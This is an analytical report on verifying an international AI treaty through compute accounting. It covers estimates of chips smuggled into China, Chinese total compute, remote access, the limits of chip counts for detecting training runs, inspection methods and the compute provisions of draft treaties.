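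Smuggling estimates are easy to confuse because some count chips and others count H100-equivalents (H100e). Tavenner's CSET article cites an estimate of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips is consistent with that estimate. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 also appears consistent, but it is in H100e and corresponds to only 378,000 chips.

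In November, Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credited Epoch AI with a larger estimate of about two million chips for the same two years. This is almost twice the top of the range in Epoch AI's April report. Epoch AI may have revised its estimate since April, but Fernholz doesn't cite a newer report.

Chip IDs and serial numbers could replace some of this guesswork. In November, Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai company's loan documents, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Treaty inspectors would need the power to demand the buyer's name from every company that had handled the rack.

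Smuggled chips can still be accounted for under a treaty. Smuggling them breaks American export rules, but selling them inside China isn't illegal. If Beijing declared the chips and inspectors found them, they would count as verified holdings. A treaty that promised not to penalize past smuggling would give China less reason to hide them.

### China's total computing power

Smuggled chips are only one part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria tried in April 2026 to count all of it.

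| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends, as if the four estimates were all wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million H100e. It would still be 1.8 million H100e wide, equivalent to 360 clusters of 5,000.

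Legal purchases are the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies. They total almost two million chips but only 460,000 H100e, because most were H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H200's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models because its memory is fast. A verifier should therefore keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert to H100e only at the end.

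ChinaTalk counted every chip acquired, without subtracting those that had burned out or been scrapped. Its figure for chips from Chinese designers includes Huawei processors, many of which contain dies made in Taiwan. A treaty's accounts would have to record those dies as either imports or Chinese production, not both.

Newer data have not settled how many AI chips China imports. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports that US officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped since Washington cleared sales of the H200 "trivial". IDC did not say which models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. If two sources can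 differ this much about one company's sales over six months, treaty negotiators could not rely on market research to count imports.

#### Checking the total from the demand side

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino then estimated how much computing power China needs. The two did not share their numbers until both had finished. ChinaTalk published his calculation the next day:

1. Running models for users and companies takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously.
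2. Chips used for this are busy about 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. With clusters running at 80 percent utilization for four months a year, this requires another 128,000.
4. The two add up to about 558,000.
5. Only about 20 percent of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

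Zakaria's total was also about 2.8 million, although Corvino quotes it as 2.7 million. ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that its estimate might be roughly right, while Corvino acknowledged that both totals could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

The match is weak evidence, mainly because of the last step. Corvino based the 20 percent on conversations and the range others commonly suggest, and he considers 10 to 30 percent plausible. The total is 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent, so it could be made to agree with almost any supply estimate between those figures.

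The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment. But his 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he has allowed for quiet hours and gaps between training runs. At a given moment, 237,000 chips would be running models and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 would be training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half his total.

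The two totals may not cover the same chips either. Corvino says his counts every chip China has bought, while Zakaria's includes about a million chips abroad that Chinese companies only rent. Without those, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million.

#### Later estimates

Estimates from later in 2026 are much higher. In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's computing power at 4.6 million H100e, including a million used remotely, and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews.

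In late November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that remote access made up about a fifth of China's supply, and that rented clusters good enough for the most advanced models came to about 1.2 million H100s. These figures imply a total supply of around six million, more than twice ChinaTalk's April estimate. ChinaTalk had built a new model between the two estimates, so the difference does not reflect growth alone.

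A Chinese government research official put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The official's figure equals about 2.6 million H100e if it was measured at 16-bit precision, but only 1.3 million if it was measured at 8-bit. A treaty would have to specify the precision for such declarations to be meaningful, and it would do better to require a list of chips.

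### Chips in one country, users in another

Through remote access, a company in Shenzhen can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on them without any chip entering China. Investor Stephen Wu explained in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it."

Even perfect accounting would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. Inspectors would find the chips there, enter them under Malaysia's verified holdings and record nothing missing. Moving them to China's account would not help much, because an American company might rent the same chips the following month. If every country's total included all the chips its companies could rent, the totals would add up to more chips than exist.

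Estimates of remote access are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's April figure of about one million H100e starts from known overseas clusters and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, with a figure near the lower bound more likely. The upper bound is an estimate of the computing power left after American AI labs have rented theirs.

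*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad.

On November 16, BIS issued a rule that could produce better data. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centers that don't answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators. The rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States. ChinaTalk considers it a landmark but doubts that Washington will enforce it.

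The customer record is the useful part of this rule for a treaty. Each data center would keep one list of its chips and another of the companies using them, and inspectors would check both. Most of the chips may be at a few large sites. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But ChinaTalk says the least understood part is what Chinese firms rent from smaller cloud companies.

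### How small could the unmonitored share be?

These estimates come from a period when governments were not trying to keep joint accounts. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario AI 2027, considers what might be possible if they did. Under its "Plan A", which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China would delay the creation of AI far beyond human ability until 2040. The two governments would jointly control the supply of chips and keep them in monitored data centers.

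AI Futures thinks the unmonitored share of the world's computing power might be as low as 0.1 percent, the optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence interval. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, the group sees only about a one in ten chance of a share that low or lower. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outside summary, says the plan would track 98.5 percent of chips, leaving 1.5 percent untracked. The summary doesn't explain the figure, which could be closer to the middle of the group's range.

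The table converts both shares into H100e. The first row uses Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e for the world stock. The second row is closer to the stock in late 2026, since ChinaTalk put American computing power alone at more than 30 million H100e in October. The third is an assumption about later growth.

| World stock (H100e) | 0.1 percent unmonitored | 1.5 percent unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
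| 20 million | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| 40 million | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1.5 million |

With 20 million H100e in the world, 0.1 percent would be 20,000 H100e, or about 110 racks like the one Bloomberg traced to Shanghai. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China is about 33 times that. Those smugglers had to evade only American enforcement, with no inspectors in China, so a treaty that both governments supported should do better. But Plan A would have to do far better to reach 0.1 percent.

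A verifier would need to know the initial stock of 20 million H100e to within about 0.1 percent to confirm by subtraction that only 20,000 were missing. Outside estimates can be off by far more, as Epoch AI's first figure for Amazon's Trainium2 was. Company records would be much more accurate for chips sold directly to large cloud companies. For chips that passed through distributors before a treaty began, inspectors would have to rely on searches, whistleblowers and intelligence to learn whether 0.1 percent or 1.5 percent were missing.

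## Why a count of chips does not show what was trained, or when

If inspectors accounted for every AI chip in a country, they would know how much computing the country could do. But a limit on training applies to the computing it actually did, and the two can differ widely.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The table shows how many H100s, at that rate, would complete training runs of several sizes in 100 days. Its power column allows 1.4 kilowatts per chip, twice what the H100 itself draws.

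| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |

The last row matches the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run, though developers may well have completed larger ones since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year at that pace, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and need about 720,000 H100s.

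The 40 percent utilization figure may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. The Grok 4 run would take 165,000 chips at 35 percent and about 386,000 at 15 percent. Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The article gives 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another, which suggests that outsiders know little about this figure.

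Uncertainty about the number of chips is on a similar scale. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). That many chips could support nine runs the size of Grok 4's at once, or about 4,500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if inspectors knew the exact number, they could learn from it only how many runs were possible.

### How developers divide their chips

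Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 percent of the world's stock. At 40 percent utilization, OpenAI's chips could perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 44 training runs the size of Grok 4's. OpenAI certainly didn't do that many, because it also has around a billion users to serve and a large research program to run.

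According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 split closer to 60:40 in favor of R&D, with $4.1 billion for R&D and about $2.7 billion for serving users, based on press reports of the company's projections. More recent accounts are less detailed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a sum that covers both training models and running them for customers.

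R&D compute is itself mostly something other than the training runs that a treaty would probably limit. Before a developer trains the model it will release, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never publishes. Denain and Wu worked out how much of three companies' R&D spending went to final training runs:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
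|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the share that went to final training runs by converting Epoch AI's estimates of the FLOP in each released model to dollars, using assumed utilization and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Without them, it falls to about 12 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time than a carefully prepared final run.

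If half of OpenAI's end-of-2025 chips did R&D, and a tenth of that computing went to final training runs, those runs would total roughly 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a year, enough for about two runs of Grok 4's size. At MiniMax's share, the same chips would do about five. OpenAI could also move a quarter of its experimental computing into one secret run without adding chips or changing its total R&D bill. That would free about 196,000 H100e, more than the 145,000 that a run of Grok 4's size needs.

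A chip count would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's training runs in 2025. The company's computing capacity more than quadrupled that year, from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in the year. An observer who knew only about the growth in capacity would have expected OpenAI's next flagship model to come from a much bigger training run.

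Epoch AI's explanation is that new post-training methods offered a better return than a bigger pre-training run. OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. Its total spending on R&D compute still grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because the new methods needed a lot of testing. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old pattern by using more compute than GPT-4.5.

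In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Some models from those runs did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

A group of chips can also change users. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes SpaceX's share prospectus on Colossus II, the data center where the company was training its Grok 5 model. SpaceX also rents capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Chips that serve one company's customers in March could therefore be training another company's model in July, and an inspector who counted them in both months would get the same total.

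### Whether the chips work as one machine

A chip count also leaves out the fast connections that a large run depends on. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 survey, reports that data center networks reach more than 400 gigabits a second, while links between separate sites usually offer less than 10.

*Agora* (2026), a proposal for training models over the internet, points out that conventional training assumes fast links, identical chips, and a single owner whose hardware seldom fails for long. Failures are common even under those conditions. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

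Researchers have reduced the communication needed to split a training run across sites, mostly by having each site do more work between exchanges or by compressing what the sites send. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports cutting communication by more than 95 percent without harming the model. With its method, machines on ordinary 300-megabit internet connections trained as quickly as a system with 100-gigabit links. The tests went up to about a billion parameters, which is small for a current model, and covered only one of several ways to divide a run.

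*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a larger trial, a public run in 2025 that trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters across scattered machines, and suggests that the field may be further along than many researchers realize. It also cites earlier work on a way of splitting a model in which communication shrinks relative to computation as the model grows. If that holds at much larger sizes, big runs would be easier to spread out than small experiments suggest. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an overview from October, is more cautious, finding that pre-training and fine-tuning both still run into the same obstacles when they cross from one institution to another over the public internet.

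The largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A. If Grok 4 is taken as the frontier, that would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which 145 H100s could do in 100 days. Participants in that run used AI chips, not home computers.

This record is reassuring about volunteers, but less so about governments. A state could choose its sites, connect them with dedicated fiber and fill them with identical chips, avoiding several obstacles that internet projects face. If splitting a run required 30 percent more computing, as Scher and Thiergart suppose, a Grok 4-sized run would need about 188,000 H100s, or 38 sites with 5,000 each. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a split run close to this size, and a government would have to rely on methods that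 researchers have tested only at a tiny fraction of it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs no such methods, because the 2,900 chips it requires fit easily in one building.

Inspectors could learn more about large training runs spread across several sites from fiber routes and network equipment than from chip factories. Most companies that supply the fiber and network equipment do not make AI chips, and the fiber also carries ordinary internet traffic.

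### When the computing happened

A chip can work for years after it leaves the factory. In four years, a cluster of 145,000 H100s could complete 14 training runs the size of Grok 4's, but the factory records would be the same if it completed one or none.

A patient owner could finish one such run with about 40,000 H100s in a year, or with 20,000 in two years. Few commercial developers would accept such a delay, because a rival would release a better model first, but a government that wanted a forbidden model and faced no competitor might accept it.

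The date of a training run is not always clear, even to the developer. Developers save copies of a model during training so they can stop and resume later, as Meta's engineers had to do with Llama 3. Suppose a treaty allowed only runs that began before January 1, 2028. A company could start dozens of small runs in December 2027, save the results, and continue the most promising one through 2028. Post-training might follow months later, possibly on different chips in another country. Inspectors would need records from each site showing which saved copy each job started from.

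Production data can set an earliest possible date for a training run. If a country had only 5,000 H100e until the end of 2026, it could not have trained a model of Grok 4's size by then, whatever its officials later claimed. Rapid growth in chip sales makes this reasoning more useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months provide about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold, so the largest runs possible today were mostly impossible a year or two ago. This reasoning does not work for small runs, which could have been done on older chips at any time.

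### What a given amount of compute can produce

Even if inspectors knew exactly how much compute a run had used, they would know only roughly how capable the resulting model was. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the low end of the published estimates, matching a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 10²⁴ FLOP after a little less than six years. The number of H100s needed would fall from 145,000 to 290. At the high end, sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take about 18 months.

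That range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. That price also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it is a poor proxy for progress in training algorithms. Still, the variation suggests that any single rate written into a treaty would be wrong for many abilities.

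A comment in the LessWrong forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, 100 to 200 times less than its estimate for GPT-4.5. About 870 H100s could do that much computation in 100 days. A forum comment is weaker evidence than a published analysis, and this one compares compute, not ability. But both models became serious competitors, and a verifier looking for clusters of 100,000 chips would have missed them.

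Post-training has weakened the link further. Until recently, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In September 2024 they began releasing "reasoning models", whose post-training teaches them to work through a problem step by step. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on post-training.

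At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $2 million rents 280 to 560 chips for 100 days. A cluster of that size could make a large difference to a model that someone else had pre-trained, though a treaty might treat it as harmless. Post-training budgets have since grown, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this growth rate could not continue for much more than a year, because post-training would soon use as much compute as the rest of the run.

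These figures support skepticism about chip counting, but the testing behind a new method usually takes far more compute than the method itself. OpenAI needed a multibillion-dollar research program to find out how to post-train GPT-5. A limit on total chips would restrict that research, even if it could not stop anyone from copying the results. Copying does seem to take less compute. Denain and Wu expect a company that learns from the leaders to skip many experiments, and they note Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's low share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

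A country may not need to train anything. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI also expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year. A government could download such a model and use its whole chip stock to run it, and a training limit would not apply.

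The H100-equivalent (H100e) is also becoming a less informative measure of the capacity to run models. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same number of H100e could therefore differ greatly in how much AI work they could do, depending on which chips they owned.

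Developers cannot always say what counts toward a model's training compute, either. A large model can write the training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train the larger model should then count toward the smaller one's total. Counting it would require inspectors to trace the models behind the training data back through several companies, but if it were left out, a developer could keep a run below any limit by moving part of the work into data generation.

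### What a count can still rule out

A chip count is useful for verifying training because it puts an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do. No matter how an owner schedules, labels or spreads out the work, the total cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time available. The next table gives the total for one year, first at 40 percent utilization and then at the H100's full 16-bit speed, which nobody reaches in practice.

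| Chips | FLOP in a year at 40 percent | FLOP in a year at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40,000 H100s | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

Eight-bit arithmetic can nearly double these figures. MiniMax trained its M2 model that way, so verifiers should allow for it. Even with eight-bit training, a country with fewer than about 8,000 H100s could not complete a run of Grok 4's size within a year. Inspectors could be confident of this without seeing any code or entering any data center, as long as they trusted the chip count and knew the country was not renting chips elsewhere.

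The same table shows that the argument no longer works for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand H100s can pass that total in a year, and almost any country with a modern cloud industry has that many. To rule out runs of this size by counting, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip, including those in universities and hospitals.

Consumer devices add little to the total. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten points out that even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. A treaty can therefore exclude laptops for now, although Plan A would revisit the question if production of consumer chips were on course to double.

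Skeptics and supporters of chip tracking can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the runs a chip count can rule out are the dangerous ones. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and good post-training is dangerous enough to restrict, a treaty would need evidence from the places where the chips run.

### Evidence from inside the data center

Compute accounting starts from the chip count. A data center with 20,000 H100s would provide 48 million chip-hours over 100 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization would use about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 14 percent of the total. An operator who could prove that lawful work used more than 86 percent would show that no such run took place there. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 98.5 percent.

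Scattered runs make this harder. If a government split the 10²⁵ run evenly among ten such data centers, each would have to hide only 1.4 percent of its chip-hours. Inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country, which they can do only if they know about all the data centers. A chip balance helps most here, because the hours of any missing chip are also missing from that total.

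Operators could also cheat by overstating how much chip time their lawful work took. They might register a job that needed eight million chip-hours as ten million, leaving two million for something else. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem how to estimate the best possible utilization, and the power use that should go with it, from a workload and a description of the cluster.

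#### Re-running part of the work

To find out whether the registry is true, inspectors could repeat some of the declared work. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator records each job's code, data, starting model and some intermediate results.
2. The verifier picks a random sample of the recorded work after the operator can no longer change the record.
3. A data center that both sides trust repeats those pieces.
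4. It reports whether the results match, and nothing else.

The sample can be small. If 14 percent of the chip-hours in the example were false, 20 pieces chosen at random would include at least one false one about 96 percent of the time. At 1.4 percent, inspectors would need a little more than 200 for a similar chance. They should sample by chip-hour rather than by job, because a cheating operator could hide a very large run in one false entry among thousands of true ones.

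Scher and Thiergart call setting up the trusted data center "a tall order" for governments. The center would handle code and model parameters that a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the computers inside. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need tests to detect code and data that an operator had designed to fool the re-run. The same model can also give slightly different results when it runs twice, so engineers would have to control this variation before a mismatch could count as evidence.

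In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to re-run work without new chips. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between the operator's machines. The operator would keep the recordings, and the verifier would receive only their hashes, similar to those in Cankaya's proposal for TSMC's chip IDs. Later the verifier would choose some recordings at random. The operator would have to load these into an isolated set of computers, which would repeat the work and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

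This design would supply the information missing from production data. Cankaya wants the record to identify every pass of data through a model and show which hardware processed it and when. He thinks a treaty would need this much detail, because knowing only a model's total training compute, or the division between training and inference, would not be enough against a state that was cheating secretly.

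He argues that a secret cheat is easier to deter than an open attacker because inspectors need to catch the cheat only once. He aims for a system that uses existing parts, takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. The paper is a working draft that he published to attract corrections. It does not settle how governments should respond to a failed check, which might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Excusing every mismatch would give cheats a ready explanation, but the agreement would soon collapse if governments treated each one as a violation.

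#### Watching the hardware instead of the code

Governments might refuse any method that exposes their code, so researchers have looked for signs that inspectors could observe from outside, such as power use. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training as inference by making it, for example, 20 percent slower, a delay that a government could easily accept. They suggest that inspectors review the code once while measuring the chips' power draw, then watch for departures from that pattern. Inspectors would need access to the code again only when the operator changed models.

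A more ambitious option is to put a small secure computer next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The secure computer could log what the chip did or block certain work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. Building the same functions into the AI chips might take three to five years. Both sides would have to trust the secure computer, and a simple device is easier to trust than a processor with 80 billion transistors.

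Bandwidth limits are the closest to being ready. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger results that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with minor changes to existing network equipment, while inspectors used cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had rewired it. The inspectors would not need to see any code.

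A pod can still train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so pods of this size would suit a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but not one of 10²⁴. If a distributed training method that cuts communication by 95 percent worked for large models, connections once too slow for training could become fast enough, and inspectors would have to tighten the bandwidth limit. Operators would object, because pictures and video need far more bandwidth than text and may already exceed the limits proposed today.

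## Which treaty provisions production data could and could not support

Most proposed AI treaties do more than limit training. The longer drafts also have rules on chip factories, equipment sales, data center registers, research and model testing. Factory records would help a great deal in enforcing some of these rules and very little in enforcing others.

Two draft treaties set out such rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the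 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither draft is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet and call their numbers best guesses.

Both drafts use the same three limits on training compute:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- So would post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
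- Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP before starting them.

Members would also have to keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues add a 1,280-gigabyte limit on the group's total memory to make it harder to split a forbidden run among many small groups.

In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority vote.

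### Factories and the machines inside them

Both drafts are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other under a "presumption of approval," which does not cover equipment sales. Scher and colleagues would require Washington and Beijing to agree to each equipment sale, after judging the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty.

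The notes in *If Anyone Builds It* point out that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for many. They warn that a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

In China, an immersion lithography machine that ran nonstop and printed only AI chips could process about 20,000 wafers a year at the 7 nm level. At 20 good dies per wafer, that makes 400,000 dies, enough for 200,000 of Huawei's two-die chips, or about 155,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Real output would be much lower, but the machine could repeat it every year, whereas a sale of H100s adds computing power only once.

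To limit the damage from a withdrawal, Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues have a similar clause but admit that such barriers are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Refusing to sell a state chipmaking equipment is safer than relying on it to surrender the equipment when it leaves.

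Equipment makers' delivery records are well suited to checking compliance with these rules. An unapproved sale by a cooperating company would show up on its next delivery list, long before the machine had printed a working AI chip. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants, because a machine can change hands, and would need suppliers' records to find parts and upgrades.

The most likely mistake is to assume that a new plant or machine is for AI. The plant may make phone processors or car chips, and the machine may be idle in a warehouse. Inspectors could also miss machines. When Scher and colleagues suggest which inputs to monitor first, the only equipment they name is the EUV machine, but SMIC makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines. A treaty would need to count DUV machines too, including those that Chinese companies are starting to build.

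### Halting or capping chip production

A halt on AI chip production is easier to check than a cap. If members agreed to stop on January 1, 2028, one chip from a wafer started after that date would prove a breach, and the chip's ID could lead inspectors to its production lot. To prove that a country had exceeded a cap of one million chips, inspectors would have to count more than a million and defend the count against claims about scrap and yield.

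The treaty would need to specify which stage of chip production must stop. Huawei reportedly sold chips in 2025 that contained dies made before sanctions took effect. If the treaty halted only wafer processing, a company could keep packaging old dies for months, and inspectors who saw new chips might wrongly suspect a secret factory.

Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a partial halt, which would require a plant to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. The plant could restart only after the coalition's technical body declared the tracking acceptable, and either the United States or China could veto that decision. Elsewhere in the draft, the veto protects a country from action by its rival. Here, either country could stop the other's plant from restarting by refusing to accept the tracking. Negotiators would probably want a neutral test instead.

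Both drafts also discuss a complete ban on new AI chips as an alternative if governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling. In both, the preferred option is to let production continue, because the chips are useful for applications the treaty would allow. Even a complete ban would need inspectors to check that the plants had closed or were making only other chips.

Neither text specifies how many lost chips would show that monitoring had failed. Output in 2025 was more than 10 million H100e, so a loss of 1 percent would be more than 100,000, enough for 20 clusters of 5,000. Governments for and against a ban could both cite that figure, so the treaty should set the threshold in advance.

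Short of a ban, Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could replace old chips and expand modestly, but not build a stockpile for use after a country leaves the treaty. Inspectors could check compliance using packaging and memory records, and their margin of error would depend mostly on how well they checked scrap and stock. They would detect a large breach within weeks of the chips leaving packaging, but might not detect a small one until they compared the year's records.

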